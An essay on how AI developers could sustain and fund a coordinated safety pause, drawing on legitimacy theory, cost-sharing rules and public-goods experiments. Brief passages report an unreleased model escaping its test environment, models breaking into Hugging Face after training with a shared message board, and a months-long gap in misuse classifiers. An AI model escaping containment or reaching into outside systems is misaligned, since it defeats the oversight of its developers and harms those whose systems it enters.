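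Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard of normative legitimacy between two views they reject, that the consent of states is enough and that global institutions must meet the same democratic standards as states. Consent can mean little when the alternatives are bad. Poor countries consented to new trade rules in negotiations between 1986 and 1994, but in some accounts their consent was only nominal because they had no attractive alternative. A small AI firm consents in much the same way when it adopts a testing standard to avoid losing its largest customers.

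Rules among companies also have to satisfy several groups at once. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that what legitimacy requires depends on the interaction between the communities that must accept an institution's authority and the norms of the wider society. Engineers might accept a pause rule because its tests are rigorous, while governments might reject it because no public body approved it.

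### How a norm spreads

Franck assumes an existing community with some shared idea of how to make rules. AI developers have much less to build on. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes three stages in which new norms develop among states: emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, committed advocates try to persuade others. Once enough states have adopted the norm, the cascade begins, and more states join for the sake of their reputation and standing. After internalisation, people take the norm for granted and follow it largely out of habit.

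Calls for AI companies to pause belong mostly to the first stage. A cascade might bring in developers that persuasion had not reached, but those that joined for their reputation would have less reason to comply when nobody was watching. A norm among nearly two hundred states can spread widely even if some refuse to join. But only a few developers build the most advanced AI, and in the example of A and B, a single holdout is enough to make restraint collapse.

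### The sceptics' argument

Some scholars think that writers in this literature mistake self-interest for obedience. They agree with many of their opponents that states usually comply with treaties. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a "managerial school" that considers formal enforcement almost irrelevant because states rarely break their agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little attention to enforcement, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement would not matter in more ambitious agreements. They argue that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require only what they would have done anyway.

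In the original table, B will match A's restraint as long as delay costs it no more than 7. Suppose a shorter delay, costing B 6, would prevent the accident just as well. If the developers agreed on that delay and trusted each other, both would comply even if neither felt obliged to. B would gain by breaking an agreement that cost it 9, but someone who looked only at the developers' record might expect them to keep any agreement, including that one. AI companies that write their own safety rules have the same opportunity to promise only what they already intend to do.

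Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, examined rules that states supposedly follow out of custom, including those on neutrality in war, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea. They found that most of these rules reflected only interests that happened to coincide. They explain the rest as pairs of states cooperating because they dealt with each other repeatedly, or as strong states coercing weak ones. They doubt that custom produces cooperation among many states at once. If they are right, a shared norm among AI developers is unlikely to work, because it would have to bind several companies and governments at once.

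The two sides interpret diplomatic immunity differently. When militants seized American diplomats in Tehran in 1979 with the Iranian government's encouragement, the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice supported immunity. They declined to consider whether earlier American help for the Shah's brutal secret police might excuse the seizure. Franck attributes this response to the authority of a very old rule. But a theory based on self-interest predicts the same response, because almost every state that receives diplomats also sends them, so each benefits from immunity and can retaliate when another state violates it.

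The Nicaraguan case is also weaker evidence for Franck than it first appears, because the clarity of one word influenced what the United States' lawyers argued more than what its government did. The United States did not use the excuse that would have sounded absurd, but after it lost, it never paid the reparations the court found it owed.

### Replies and the test of costly restraint

One reply is that states would have little reason to bargain so hard over a treaty's terms, or to weaken them, if they expected to ignore it. This suggests that they expect some harm from breaking even modest agreements, though it does not show that they will comply with demanding ones.

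Other critics agree that states act from self-interest, but think Goldsmith and Posner separate interest from law too sharply. A rule can change what is in a state's interest, for instance by making a breach more damaging to its reputation. *Translation of Common Sense*, a contribution to the same debate, adds that custom may constrain states in the short term and still reflect their long-term interests. Rules also define what counts as a breach. If A releases a model after four weeks of testing, B cannot fairly accuse it of defecting unless they had a shared understanding of how long to test.

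These replies make a good case that rules affect conduct, but they explain the effect by reputation and retaliation, so a sceptic could accept them and still deny that legitimacy has any force of its own. Bicchieri goes further, arguing that some people comply with a rule because they accept it, even when nobody could catch them breaking it.

Restraint is evidence of a working norm, rather than of coinciding interests, if it continues when defecting would bring a higher payoff. In the original table, A gets 8 from joint restraint and 3 from defecting alone, so its restraint is not evidence of a norm. Suppose a new market opened and A could now get 9 by defecting alone. If A had restrained itself only for the higher payoff, it would now defect, so those payoffs could no longer explain continued restraint.

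Real companies are harder to judge. An observer would have to know what a company would have done without the norm, and whether it could have gained by defecting. An apparent sacrifice may also be an investment in reputation or a way to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's slowdown in August was costly, but it came after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A company that has just lost control of a model has good reasons to slow down even if it feels no obligation to its rivals.

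Secret restraint would be better evidence, because it wins no praise. But even if court documents revealed years later that a company had secretly held back a profitable model, its managers might have acted from a private conviction that they would have followed in any circumstances. On Bicchieri's account, someone following a norm would reconsider once others stopped complying, but so would a purely self-interested developer in an assurance game. To identify a norm, an observer would therefore need to see a developer keep restraining itself when the reward for defecting rose, and stop doing so once its rivals did.

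## Rules for dividing the cost

Developers that accept a duty of restraint can still disagree about who should pay for it. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, observe that past climate talks centred largely on how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. Similarly, an agreement among all AI developers to test every new model for six weeks would not settle who should bear the cost of waiting.

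### Separate costs and equal shares

The simplest rule is that each developer bears its own costs. Nobody has to measure anyone else's losses or send money to a competitor, and every developer has a reason to find cheaper ways to be safe. It also fits a common view of responsibility, since most people expect a carmaker to pay for its own crash tests. The rule is hardest on developers for which restraint is expensive, such as a small firm that depends on one model. That firm could object that its costs are high because it is small, and that its model is no more dangerous than anyone else's.

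Leaders have an extra reason to like this rule, because it doesn't require them to help a rival. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) reports an experiment in which claims people had acquired in the past affected their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reached agreement. These claims mattered whether or not the negotiators had a legal right to what they claimed. A laboratory that has worked for years to get ahead may feel entitled to its lead in the same way, and resent paying a follower to slow down.

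Parties that want to split a cost equally must first agree on what to equalise. Lange and colleagues describe two climate rules that both sound equal. Under one, a country with 10% of the world's people gets 10% of the permitted emissions. Under the other, every country cuts its emissions by the same percentage, so a country that currently produces 10% of emissions gets 10% of the permitted emissions.

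Governments could limit the computing power used to train AI in the same two ways. An allowance per head would give India about four times as much as the United States, which could object that India lacks the laboratories to use much of it. An equal percentage cut would leave every country's share unchanged, and countries that are behind could object that this makes the current ranking permanent. Developers could also each pay an equal amount towards the total cost, but a small firm would complain that the payment could bankrupt it while hardly affecting a larger rival.

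### Means, responsibility and benefit

An ability-to-pay rule answers the small firm's complaint. Rich parties should pay more because the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for them than for poor ones. The largest technology companies and the richest countries would pay most of the cost. A company that earns its money from advertising could reasonably object that its wealth has little to do with the danger of its models, and that it would be paying for the precautions of smaller, more reckless laboratories. A fast-growing AI company might object to measuring ability to pay by revenue, since a company can have large revenues and still lose money.

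Another principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. It seems wrong for a company to keep the profits from a dangerous activity while others bear the risk, and a company that has to pay for the risk has a reason to reduce it. Under this principle, the developers of the most capable models would probably pay most, along with the countries that host them. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing AI safety as a shared global responsibility could weaken the accountability of these developers and states, which have disproportionate power to make AI development safe.

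It is hard to measure how much risk each developer has created. A careful leader may be less dangerous than a careless follower with a weaker model. Computing power is easier to measure, but the parties would have to choose which years to count, and that choice can matter as much as the principle. Lange and colleagues estimated what the European Union would pay under several climate rules. Making polluters pay in proportion to their current emissions was the cheapest for the EU. When the same rule counted emissions from 1860 to 2020, it became one of the most expensive. Early AI developers would prefer a rule based on this year's training to one based on the past decade's. They could argue that the risks were poorly understood when they started, and that followers built on the research they published.

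The costs could instead fall on whoever benefits from the protection. This addresses free riding directly, because everyone who gains from a precaution helps pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety research if others expect them to share the results while bearing the whole cost. This rule would help with that problem too, because rivals that used the research would have to contribute.

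Because the benefit rule charges each party in proportion to its gain from safety, it also ensures that no party pays more than safety is worth to it, as long as the total gain exceeds the total cost. But those with the most to lose from an accident would pay the most, even if they had done nothing to cause the risk. A country with fragile infrastructure and no AI industry could fairly say it was paying others not to harm it.

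### Lighter or later duties

Parties can also divide the burden by giving parties that are behind easier duties or more time to meet them. The UN climate convention includes a version of this idea, called "common but differentiated responsibilities". It responded to developing countries' fear that emissions limits would slow their industrialisation, and Blomquist and colleagues expect a similar objection to AI safety requirements. Some critics reply that safe AI will eventually make every country much richer. Blomquist and colleagues think developing countries probably cannot justify accepting that promise while they have no say in how others govern the technology.

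Leaders would carry more of the cost, at least at first, and could object that followers will use the extra time to catch up. Being behind in AI is also different from being poor. A wealthy company that started late may be a year behind the leaders, but it has a much weaker claim to lighter duties than a poor country that wants to use AI in its hospitals.

Whether lighter duties are safe depends on how restraint prevents harm. Blomquist and colleagues compare some safety problems to disease control, where poor monitoring in one country can endanger all the others. The accident that A and B want to prevent is of this kind, so B needs help with the cost of delay rather than an exemption from delaying. Other problems depend on everyone's combined effort, so a leader can do more to make up for a follower that does less. Sometimes one laboratory's discovery is enough to protect everyone. A follower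 could then safely do none of the research, though it might still owe part of the cost.

### Applying the rules to A and B

In the two-developer example, delay costs A 2 and B 9, a total of 11, and either could get 3 by defecting while the other showed restraint. The table shows what happens if each bears its own cost, if they share the total equally, or if they divide it in proportion to revenue when A's revenue is three times B's.

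| Rule | A bears | B bears | A pays B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own costs | 2 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | B defects |
| Equal shares | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Restraint is stable |
| Shares by revenue | 8.25 | 2.75 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 7.25 | A defects |

If both bear their own costs, there is no side payment, and B would rather defect and get 3 than restrain itself and get 1. Under equal shares, neither can gain by defecting alone, though each still has to trust the other to restrain itself. The revenue rule is fair by a reasonable standard, but it fails because it leaves A with 1.75 when A could get 3 by defecting. B would expect this and defect too, so both would get 0.

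Restraint is stable only if A bears between 4 and 7 of the 11, or roughly 36% to 64% of the total. The revenue rule would therefore work if A earned up to 1.75 times as much as B, but not if it earned three times as much.

Dividing the cost by benefit gives the same result as equal shares here, because the accident would cost each developer 10. If the accident would instead cost A 15 and B 5, A would bear 8.25 of the cost of delay and B would bear 2.75. Both would gain from joint restraint, but B would gain only 2.25, so B would defect.

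A's managers might think the revenue rule so fair that they would follow it anyway. Breaking it would have to seem as bad to them as losing more than 1.25, the difference between 3 and 1.75. So a rule's moral appeal can make a larger payment possible, but only if the rule appeals to the party that has to pay.

### Why parties favour rules that suit them

In theory, A and B should settle on a payment quickly. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out a standard model in which two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection shrinks the total to a fraction δ of its previous value. The party that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total, and the other accepts at once because it can't do better by waiting. Joint restraint is worth 9 to A and B together. If each rejection destroyed a tenth of the remaining value, whoever offered first would get about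 4.7 and the other about 4.3. A would pay B about 3.3 if A went first and 3.7 if B did, and either payment would keep both from defecting.

Real negotiations often break down partly because each side's idea of fairness tends to favour itself. In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues tested this in an experiment, described by Autor, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Both negotiators read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had read them. Each then estimated what settlement a neutral person would consider fair and what a judge had awarded. They had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect.

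Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their estimates. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for the gap between the two sides' estimates, which suggests that biased reading caused the extra failures to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

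*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) also describes an older study about pay. Participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Those who imagined working the ten hours themselves thought they deserved $35.24 on average. When someone else had worked the ten hours, participants thought that person deserved $30.29. Equal hourly pay would have given the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would have given them $25, so participants leaned towards the rule that favoured them, but their average answers didn't fully match it.

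The bias also appears when delay hurts both sides. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) studied negotiations in which failing to agree led to a strike that was costly for both parties. The negotiators still judged fairness in their own favour, and Thompson and Loewenstein link this bias to costly delays in settlement.

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small stakes, but experience may not remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found it among lawyers as well as law students. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence from pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where one question was which other districts made a fair comparison. Autor points out that negotiators may have chosen their answers for tactical reasons.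 In the same way, an AI developer that wanted to avoid a pause might compare itself with the rivals that had not paused.

Lange and colleagues looked for the same pattern among governments. In 2004 they emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. Respondents judged how strongly the EU, the United States, Russia and a bloc of developing countries that included China would support each of four rules: equal emissions per head, equal percentage cuts, payment by polluters and ability to pay. The researchers separately estimated what each rule would cost each party.

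The cheaper a rule was for the EU, the more support respondents expected the EU to give it. Payment by polluters was the cheapest rule, and 78% of respondents expected the EU to support it strongly. Only 40% expected strong support for equal emissions per head, the most expensive rule. For the EU, Russia and the United States, a rule's cost significantly reduced the support that respondents expected for it. There was no significant link for the developing countries, perhaps because the bloc included both fast-growing economies and much poorer ones. Respondents thought ability to pay was the rule Americans were least likely to support, even though it was the cheapest for the United States under projections of rapid growth elsewhere.

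Respondents also judged their own side's motives more kindly. About 97% of those from the EU thought self-interest played an important part in the developing countries' choice of rule, compared with 75% of those from the developing countries. For the EU's choice, the figures were 52% and 71%. The survey measured opinions about governments' positions, which may differ from the positions themselves, and very few of the respondents were American or Russian. It also could not separate sincere bias from tactics. The difference matters because better reasoning may help people who are sincerely mistaken about what is fair, but it won't change the mind of someone using fairness as a bargaining tool.

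### What makes agreement easier

The accident experiment suggests that the parties should settle the rule before they know how it will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar test of justice, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in society. AI developers already know roughly where they stand, but they don't know who will lead in three years. They could agree now that whoever leads then will pay the largest share, and decide how to measure the cost of a pause before anyone has to pause. However, a company that expects to stay small would still know which rules to oppose.

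Negotiators who already know their roles can reduce the bias by thinking about the weaknesses of their own case. Babcock and colleagues gave the accident dispute to 98 business students in 49 pairs, and asked the students in 23 of those pairs to list these weaknesses before they negotiated. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for the others, and legal costs were about half as high. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

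This is encouraging, but the students were trying to predict a judge's ruling, and developers negotiating a safety agreement have no ruling to predict unless they appoint an arbitrator. A company's lawyers may also be reluctant to write down the best arguments against their own client.

Simple rules can help because everyone can see them as a natural place to stop arguing. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. But several rules may be equally obvious. Lange and colleagues describe two people dividing $30 when one of them already has $10. They could take $15 each, or the one with $10 could take $10 and the other $20, so that both end up with $20. A and B face a similar choice between waiting equally long and sharing the cost equally. Sharing the cost equally works, but waiting equally long leaves B wanting to defect.

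Equal shares also depend on both sides reporting their costs honestly. If B claimed that delay cost it 11 instead of 9, half of the apparent total would be 6.5, and A would owe 4.5 instead of 3.5. B would gain half of whatever it added to its claim. A fixed payment would remove this incentive to exaggerate, though it might fall outside the workable range if costs changed.

Combining principles can help when each one fails on its own. Bearing one's own costs requires no payment from A, which is too little, and the revenue rule requires 6.25, which is too much. A payment of 3.125, halfway between them, gives A 4.875 and B 4.125, so neither would defect alone. A compromise also lets each side tell its investors or voters that the other accepted part of its argument. But the parties then have to agree on how to weight the principles, and they can be as self-serving about the weights as about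 the principles.

The developers could also keep the revenue rule but cap A's payment just below 5, the most A can pay without preferring to defect. But this would reward A for having more to gain by breaking the agreement. If A could get 4 rather than 3 by defecting, the cap would have to fall below 4, and A would pay less. Legal liability avoids this problem. If each developer owed a further 3 in damages after an accident, A could pay up to 8 without preferring to defect, and B would restrain even without a payment. All three rules in the table would then be stable, so A and B could choose between them on grounds of fairness.

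## Experiments on contribution when costs are unequal

In the worked examples, A and B usually defect whenever it benefits them. People in laboratory experiments are less predictable. Many give up money for their group when they could keep it and still share in what others provide, but they seldom continue for long unless someone can punish free riders. Economists have studied this mostly with the public goods game, and some have made the players unequal to see whether they still cooperate.

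### One round of the public goods game

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who had contributed nothing. A player who contributes g tokens to a project that holds G in total therefore gets

20 − g + 0.4G

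Each token in the project is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44. This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, so players who cared only about money would contribute nothing.

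Forty-four students at the University of Zurich played the game once and earned about $21 on average. Each student chose a contribution and also filled in a table showing what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly chosen player in each group then gave the amount set by their table, so the answers affected earnings.

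Half of the 44 students offered more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation. Thirteen entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens and then offered less as it rose further, and the remaining three followed none of these patterns.

Only four students matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, and Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is why contributions usually decline when people play repeatedly. Suppose three players start by giving 10 tokens each and then give 90% of what the others gave on average in the previous round, while a fourth never gives anything. The three give 6 tokens each in the second round, 3.6 in the third and about 2.2 in the fourth. Without the free rider, they would still give about 7.3 each in the fourth round.

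Conditional cooperators behave much as Bicchieri's theory says people with a norm should, since they prefer to contribute if enough others do. In a later experiment, most of those identified as strong conditional cooperators also matched contributions one for one in other versions of the game, but only when doing so made the group better off, which suggests that they were not just copying. The students who always gave nothing are a bigger problem for a voluntary norm, because evidence that others were showing restraint would not persuade them to join in.

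### What punishment adds

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used the same payoffs but let players punish one another. After seeing what each group member had contributed, a player could assign up to ten punishment points to any other member. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

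In some sessions the same four people stayed together throughout. In others the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so a player who punished a free rider would probably never meet that person again and had nothing to gain from improving their behaviour. Players punished anyway, most heavily when someone had contributed far less than the rest of the group. Average contributions in the reshuffled groups were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it, compared with 7.5 and 17 in the fixed groups.

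The difference was greatest in the final rounds. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In twelve earlier experiments without punishment, with 1,042 participants in all, 73% contributed nothing in the final round.

Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money, so at first groups earned less when they could use it. By the last round, fixed groups earned about 20% more than they did without punishment, and reshuffled groups about 10% more. A group therefore has to last long enough to recover what it spends on establishing the threat of punishment. AI developers that began enforcing a pause might face similar early losses, from both the delay and disputes over it.

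The threat of punishment can also make people contribute even when it does no good. In another experiment with groups of four, each token contributed returned only 0.8 tokens to the group in total, so contributing made members poorer on average. Contributions still rose significantly when players could punish. Widespread compliance with a pause would likewise be poor evidence that the pause reduced risk.

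### Which rules unequal groups enforce

When players are identical, equal contributions are an obvious rule. Reuben and Riedl (2013), *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, tested what happens when players differ. They put 210 students in Amsterdam into groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. Each token contributed to the project normally paid 0.5 to every member, and in half of the treatments a player could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

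In the equal groups, everyone had 20 tokens. In the others, one member was favoured and had either 40 tokens but could contribute only 20, 40 tokens and could contribute all of them, or 20 tokens but a return of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The higher return is closest to the example of A and B, because the net cost of contributing a token is then 0.25 for the favoured member and 0.5 for the others.

Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 students who had not played to judge, as neutral arbitrators, what each member ought to give. The most common answer for every type of group was that everyone should contribute the maximum, though 59% gave this answer for equal groups and only 31% for groups with unequal returns.

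The researchers then asked what the other two should give if one member fell short. For equal groups, 74% of the answers called for equal contributions. For groups with unequal returns, 29% of the answers matched a rule of equal earnings, 24% contributions in proportion to benefits, and 16% equal contributions. These students had nothing at stake, so the self-serving bias found in bargaining experiments does not explain why they disagreed. AI developers who negotiated without bias might still have several defensible rules to choose from.

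The table gives average contributions over the ten rounds and the rule that players' punishments seemed to enforce in groups that did not fully cooperate.

| Type of group | Favoured member, without and with punishment | Other members, without and with punishment | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 4.2, 16.2 | Equal contributions |
| Extra tokens, capped | 9.4, 15.3 | 6.8, 15.7 | Equal contributions |
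| Extra tokens, uncapped | 9.1, 28.3 | 7.5, 15.4 | Double from the favoured member |
| Higher return | 9.9, 14.6 | 8.6, 12.2 | Disputed |

Contributions fell towards zero in every type of group without punishment, even though most of the neutral students thought people ought to contribute. With punishment, 17 of the 43 groups reached full contributions in at least five rounds. Four of these were among the ten groups with unequal returns, so inequality didn't rule out complete cooperation.

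When the cap let favoured members contribute only 20 of their 40 tokens, they earned nearly twice as much as the others, yet both sides punished as if equal contributions were fair. When favoured members could contribute all 40, both sides expected them to give about twice as much. People's demands seem to have depended more on what each member could contribute than on what each was left with. If AI developers discuss only weeks of delay as a contribution, they may come to regard equal delays as fair and overlook the money that richer developers could also give.

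### Why unequal returns cause disputes

When groups with unequal returns fell short of full cooperation, members enforced the contribution rule that suited them. Favoured members punished as if everyone should contribute equally. The others punished as if the favoured member should contribute twice as much as each of them, which would equalise earnings.

If all three members contribute 20 tokens, the favoured member gets 45 and the others get 30 each, a total of 105. If the favoured member contributes 20 and the others contribute 10 each, everyone gets 30, a total of 90. The less favoured members earn 30 either way, so insisting on equal earnings would reduce the favoured member's earnings by 15 without increasing their own. In the original example of A and B, by contrast, B needs a larger share of the gains to have any reason to restrain itself.

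The evidence for this dispute is fairly limited. Only ten groups had both unequal returns and the option to punish, and six of them fell short. When Reuben and Riedl included the successful groups, the less favoured members' punishments looked closer to enforcing equal contributions. The rise in those members' own contributions when punishment became possible was also not statistically significant at the 5% level.

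People also respond to their own returns in different ways. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) found that around 17% of conditional cooperators gave more when they had the high return and less when they had the low one. Another 27% changed their contributions in only one of the two cases, and 25% changed them in the same direction in both. Knowing that a developer loses more than its rivals from delay would therefore not be enough to predict how much it would do in response to their restraint.

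Differences in wealth have less consistent effects. Reuben and Riedl list seven earlier experiments on unequal endowments, in which inequality lowered contributions in three, raised them in two and made no difference in two. Otten (2023), in *Cooperation in changing groups*, concludes that unequal groups cooperate in public goods problems despite disagreeing about what is right. Cooperation seems to be harder when members get different benefits from the same contribution.

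### Feuds

Reuben and Riedl's players did not learn who had punished them and had no later stage in which to retaliate. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, studied groups in which players could retaliate, which could lead to more retaliation. They compared groups whose members all had the same return with groups whose members had different returns. Members with different returns could appeal to different rules about how much each should contribute.

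*Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2020) later summarises the result: punishment was about three times as likely to start a feud in the unequal groups. A player who thinks equal contributions are fair sees punishment for not giving double as an attack, and may retaliate. Both kinds of group contributed similar amounts, but the unequal groups earned less because the cost of feuding cancelled out everything they gained from the extra cooperation.

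An observer who looked only at contributions would have thought the norm was working well. The same could happen with AI developers if they kept to a pause but spent heavily accusing and suing one another over who had done too little. The risk seems greatest when each developer can point to a reasonable rule it has followed, such as equal delays or equal costs.

### Agreement before punishment

Koch and colleagues thought earlier experiments might have exaggerated this problem because the players could not talk. In their experiment, players with unequal returns could communicate, punish or do both. Performance in a task determined who got the higher returns, which should have made unequal earnings easier to accept. Full contributions would then maximise the group's total while respecting what each player had earned.

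When players could talk from the start, nearly 90% of groups agreed on what each member should contribute. Players almost always kept these agreements when punishment was available, and groups with an agreement used about 95% less punishment than groups without one. Contributions and earnings were higher when players had both communication and punishment than when either was missing.

But about 80% of the agreements asked for less than full contributions, typically by letting the members who benefited least give less. Koch and colleagues take this as evidence that many people care about equality even when a more unequal outcome would produce more for the group. With the payoffs from Reuben and Riedl's unequal groups, complete equality would reduce the group's total by 15 tokens out of 105. Similarly, a milder AI safety rule that every developer accepts could leave more risk than a stricter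 one whose burdens some consider unfair.

Groups that could talk only from the middle of the experiment did worse. Those that had already feuded were less likely to reach agreement, and many kept punishing heavily. This suggests that AI developers should agree on how to share the cost of a pause before anyone is accused of breaking it. It is also a reason to worry about informal pauses, in which each developer follows its own idea of a fair share and learns what the others expect only when they complain.

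In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2015), players could talk and reward one another with money, but could not punish one another. According to Koch and colleagues, almost all groups agreed on a rule, and most chose equality or a compromise between equality and the largest total. Some participants agreed to a rule and then broke it.

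There was no sign that players used the money transfers to reduce inequality, so the opportunity to pay was apparently not enough to make people compensate those who benefited less. This matters for A and B because joint restraint in the original example depends on A sending money to B. Two companies could have a firmer arrangement than the players did by writing the payment and its conditions into a contract.

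Agreement is even harder when cooperation hurts someone. Koch and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Dekel and co-authors in which contributions benefited a group of three overall but harmed one member. Neither punishment nor communication increased contributions, perhaps because players did not think they had the right to harm one member for the sake of the rest. B would be in that member's position if delaying cost it more than the 10 it would save by preventing the accident. The others could not then rely on social pressure and would need to compensate B or find a cheaper precaution.

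### When contributions must reach a threshold

In the games described so far, each extra token has the same effect on the project, however much the others give. Some dangers, including the accident that threatens A and B, have a threshold instead, and contributions achieve nothing until their total reaches it.

Suppose the members of a group will lose everything they have left, with probability p, unless together they raise a fixed sum. One member has wealth w and can complete the sum by paying c. If that member pays, they keep w − c for certain. If they refuse, they keep w with probability 1 − p. A member who wants to maximise expected wealth should therefore pay if

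p > c/w

A contribution of 10 tokens is worthwhile for someone with 40 if the risk is above 25%, but for someone with 12, the risk has to be above about 83%. The poorest members would therefore be the first to abandon a rule of equal contributions. If everyone gave the same fraction of their wealth, they would all have the same cutoff.

In the earlier example, the accident would cost both developers the same, and sharing safety costs by revenue led A to defect. Here the richer member would also lose more in the disaster. A proportional rule is therefore easier to sustain when the harm grows with wealth, and a developer with a large business to lose could pay more without preferring to defect.

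The same formula shows why members need to agree about the danger. A developer that put the chance of disaster at 10% would pay at most a tenth of what it stood to lose, while one that put it at 50% would pay up to half. Even members who agreed about the risk would pay nothing if they expected the total to fall short, since their money would be wasted. Unlike punishment, advance agreement helps by letting each member know that their contribution will complete the sum.

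### From students to companies and states

The small size of the groups is one of the more realistic features of these experiments. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and they meet repeatedly in the same market, much like three or four players who stay together. Developers are therefore likely to respond to what others do and to dispute unequal benefits, as the players did. The percentages are much less informative, since finding that half of a sample of Zurich students are conditional cooperators doesn't show that half of AI companies are.

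Participants in Reuben and Riedl's experiment earned an average of €13.83 for about an hour, whereas restraint could decide whether an AI company survives. A student may pay a few tokens to punish a free rider out of anger, but a company's lawyers would consider the likely cost of a lawsuit. On the other hand, a company may have a reputation to protect, while the students were anonymous. It is hard to say which difference would matter more.

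The students also decided with their own winnings. Executives answer to investors, and heads of government to voters or a ruling party, who may replace a leader whose restraint they think sacrifices too much. The experiments measured what individuals would sacrifice, so they don't show how much an organisation would let its leader sacrifice on its behalf.

Punishment was also easier than it would be between companies or states. In Reuben and Riedl's experiment, a player could spend 1 token to destroy 3 of another player's, and a limit on punishment kept richer players from being able to do more harm than poorer ones. Hugging Face had nothing like those terms when it ruled out suing OpenAI, partly because it lacked the resources. A large developer, by contrast, could punish a small one at little cost to itself.

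Players could also recover from their mistakes, because they lost only a few tokens and could try again in the next round. Many groups with punishment ended up cooperating more than they had at the start. Companies can learn this way from minor incidents, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. It would be dangerous if the first years of an AI safety agreement resembled the early rounds of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, when contributions were lower and punishment was common.

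The players in these experiments knew one another's payoffs, or could work them out. After each round with punishment, they also saw exactly what every member of the group had contributed. AI developers usually have to guess how much restraint a rival has shown and what it cost the rival.

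## Detection, punishment and the spread of defection

Suppose developer B promises to test its new model for six weeks before its own engineers start using it, but stops testing after two. B will face consequences only if someone finds out, decides that it broke its promise and is able to penalise it. Any of these steps can fail, and a developer tempted to defect will count on that.

### How large a penalty must be

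In the original example, a developer that defects alone gets 3. A penalty of 2 that was certain to be imposed would cut this to 1, which is what B gets from joint restraint without a side payment. B would then be indifferent between restraint and defection, so even a small payment would make restraint more attractive. A gets 8 from joint restraint, so it could pay B up to 7 before defecting became more attractive. The penalty therefore widens the range of workable payments from 2–5 to 0–7. The revenue rule, which failed before because it required A to pay 6.25, would now work.

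A penalty that might never be imposed has to be larger to deter as much as a guaranteed one. If B has an even chance of being caught, then of being ruled against, and then of having to pay, it pays one time in eight. The penalty would have to be 16 to deter B as much as a guaranteed penalty of 2. A small firm may not have 16 to lose, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the firm adds no deterrence.

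### What outsiders can see

Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that a developer should pause work on any model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that rivals with similar models should pause too. They acknowledged that nobody would monitor or enforce this by default, so the scheme would depend on the developers' goodwill.

Anyone can see when a model comes out and start testing it that day, but outsiders could not tell from B's release date how long B had tested the model or when its engineers had begun to use it. Incidents become known mainly when they hurt somebody outside the company. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI trained models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after the models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in the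 classifiers (automated filters) that guard against some chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Neither lapse looks deliberate, but if a company can miss its own failures for that long, outsiders will struggle to find a violation that it is trying to hide.

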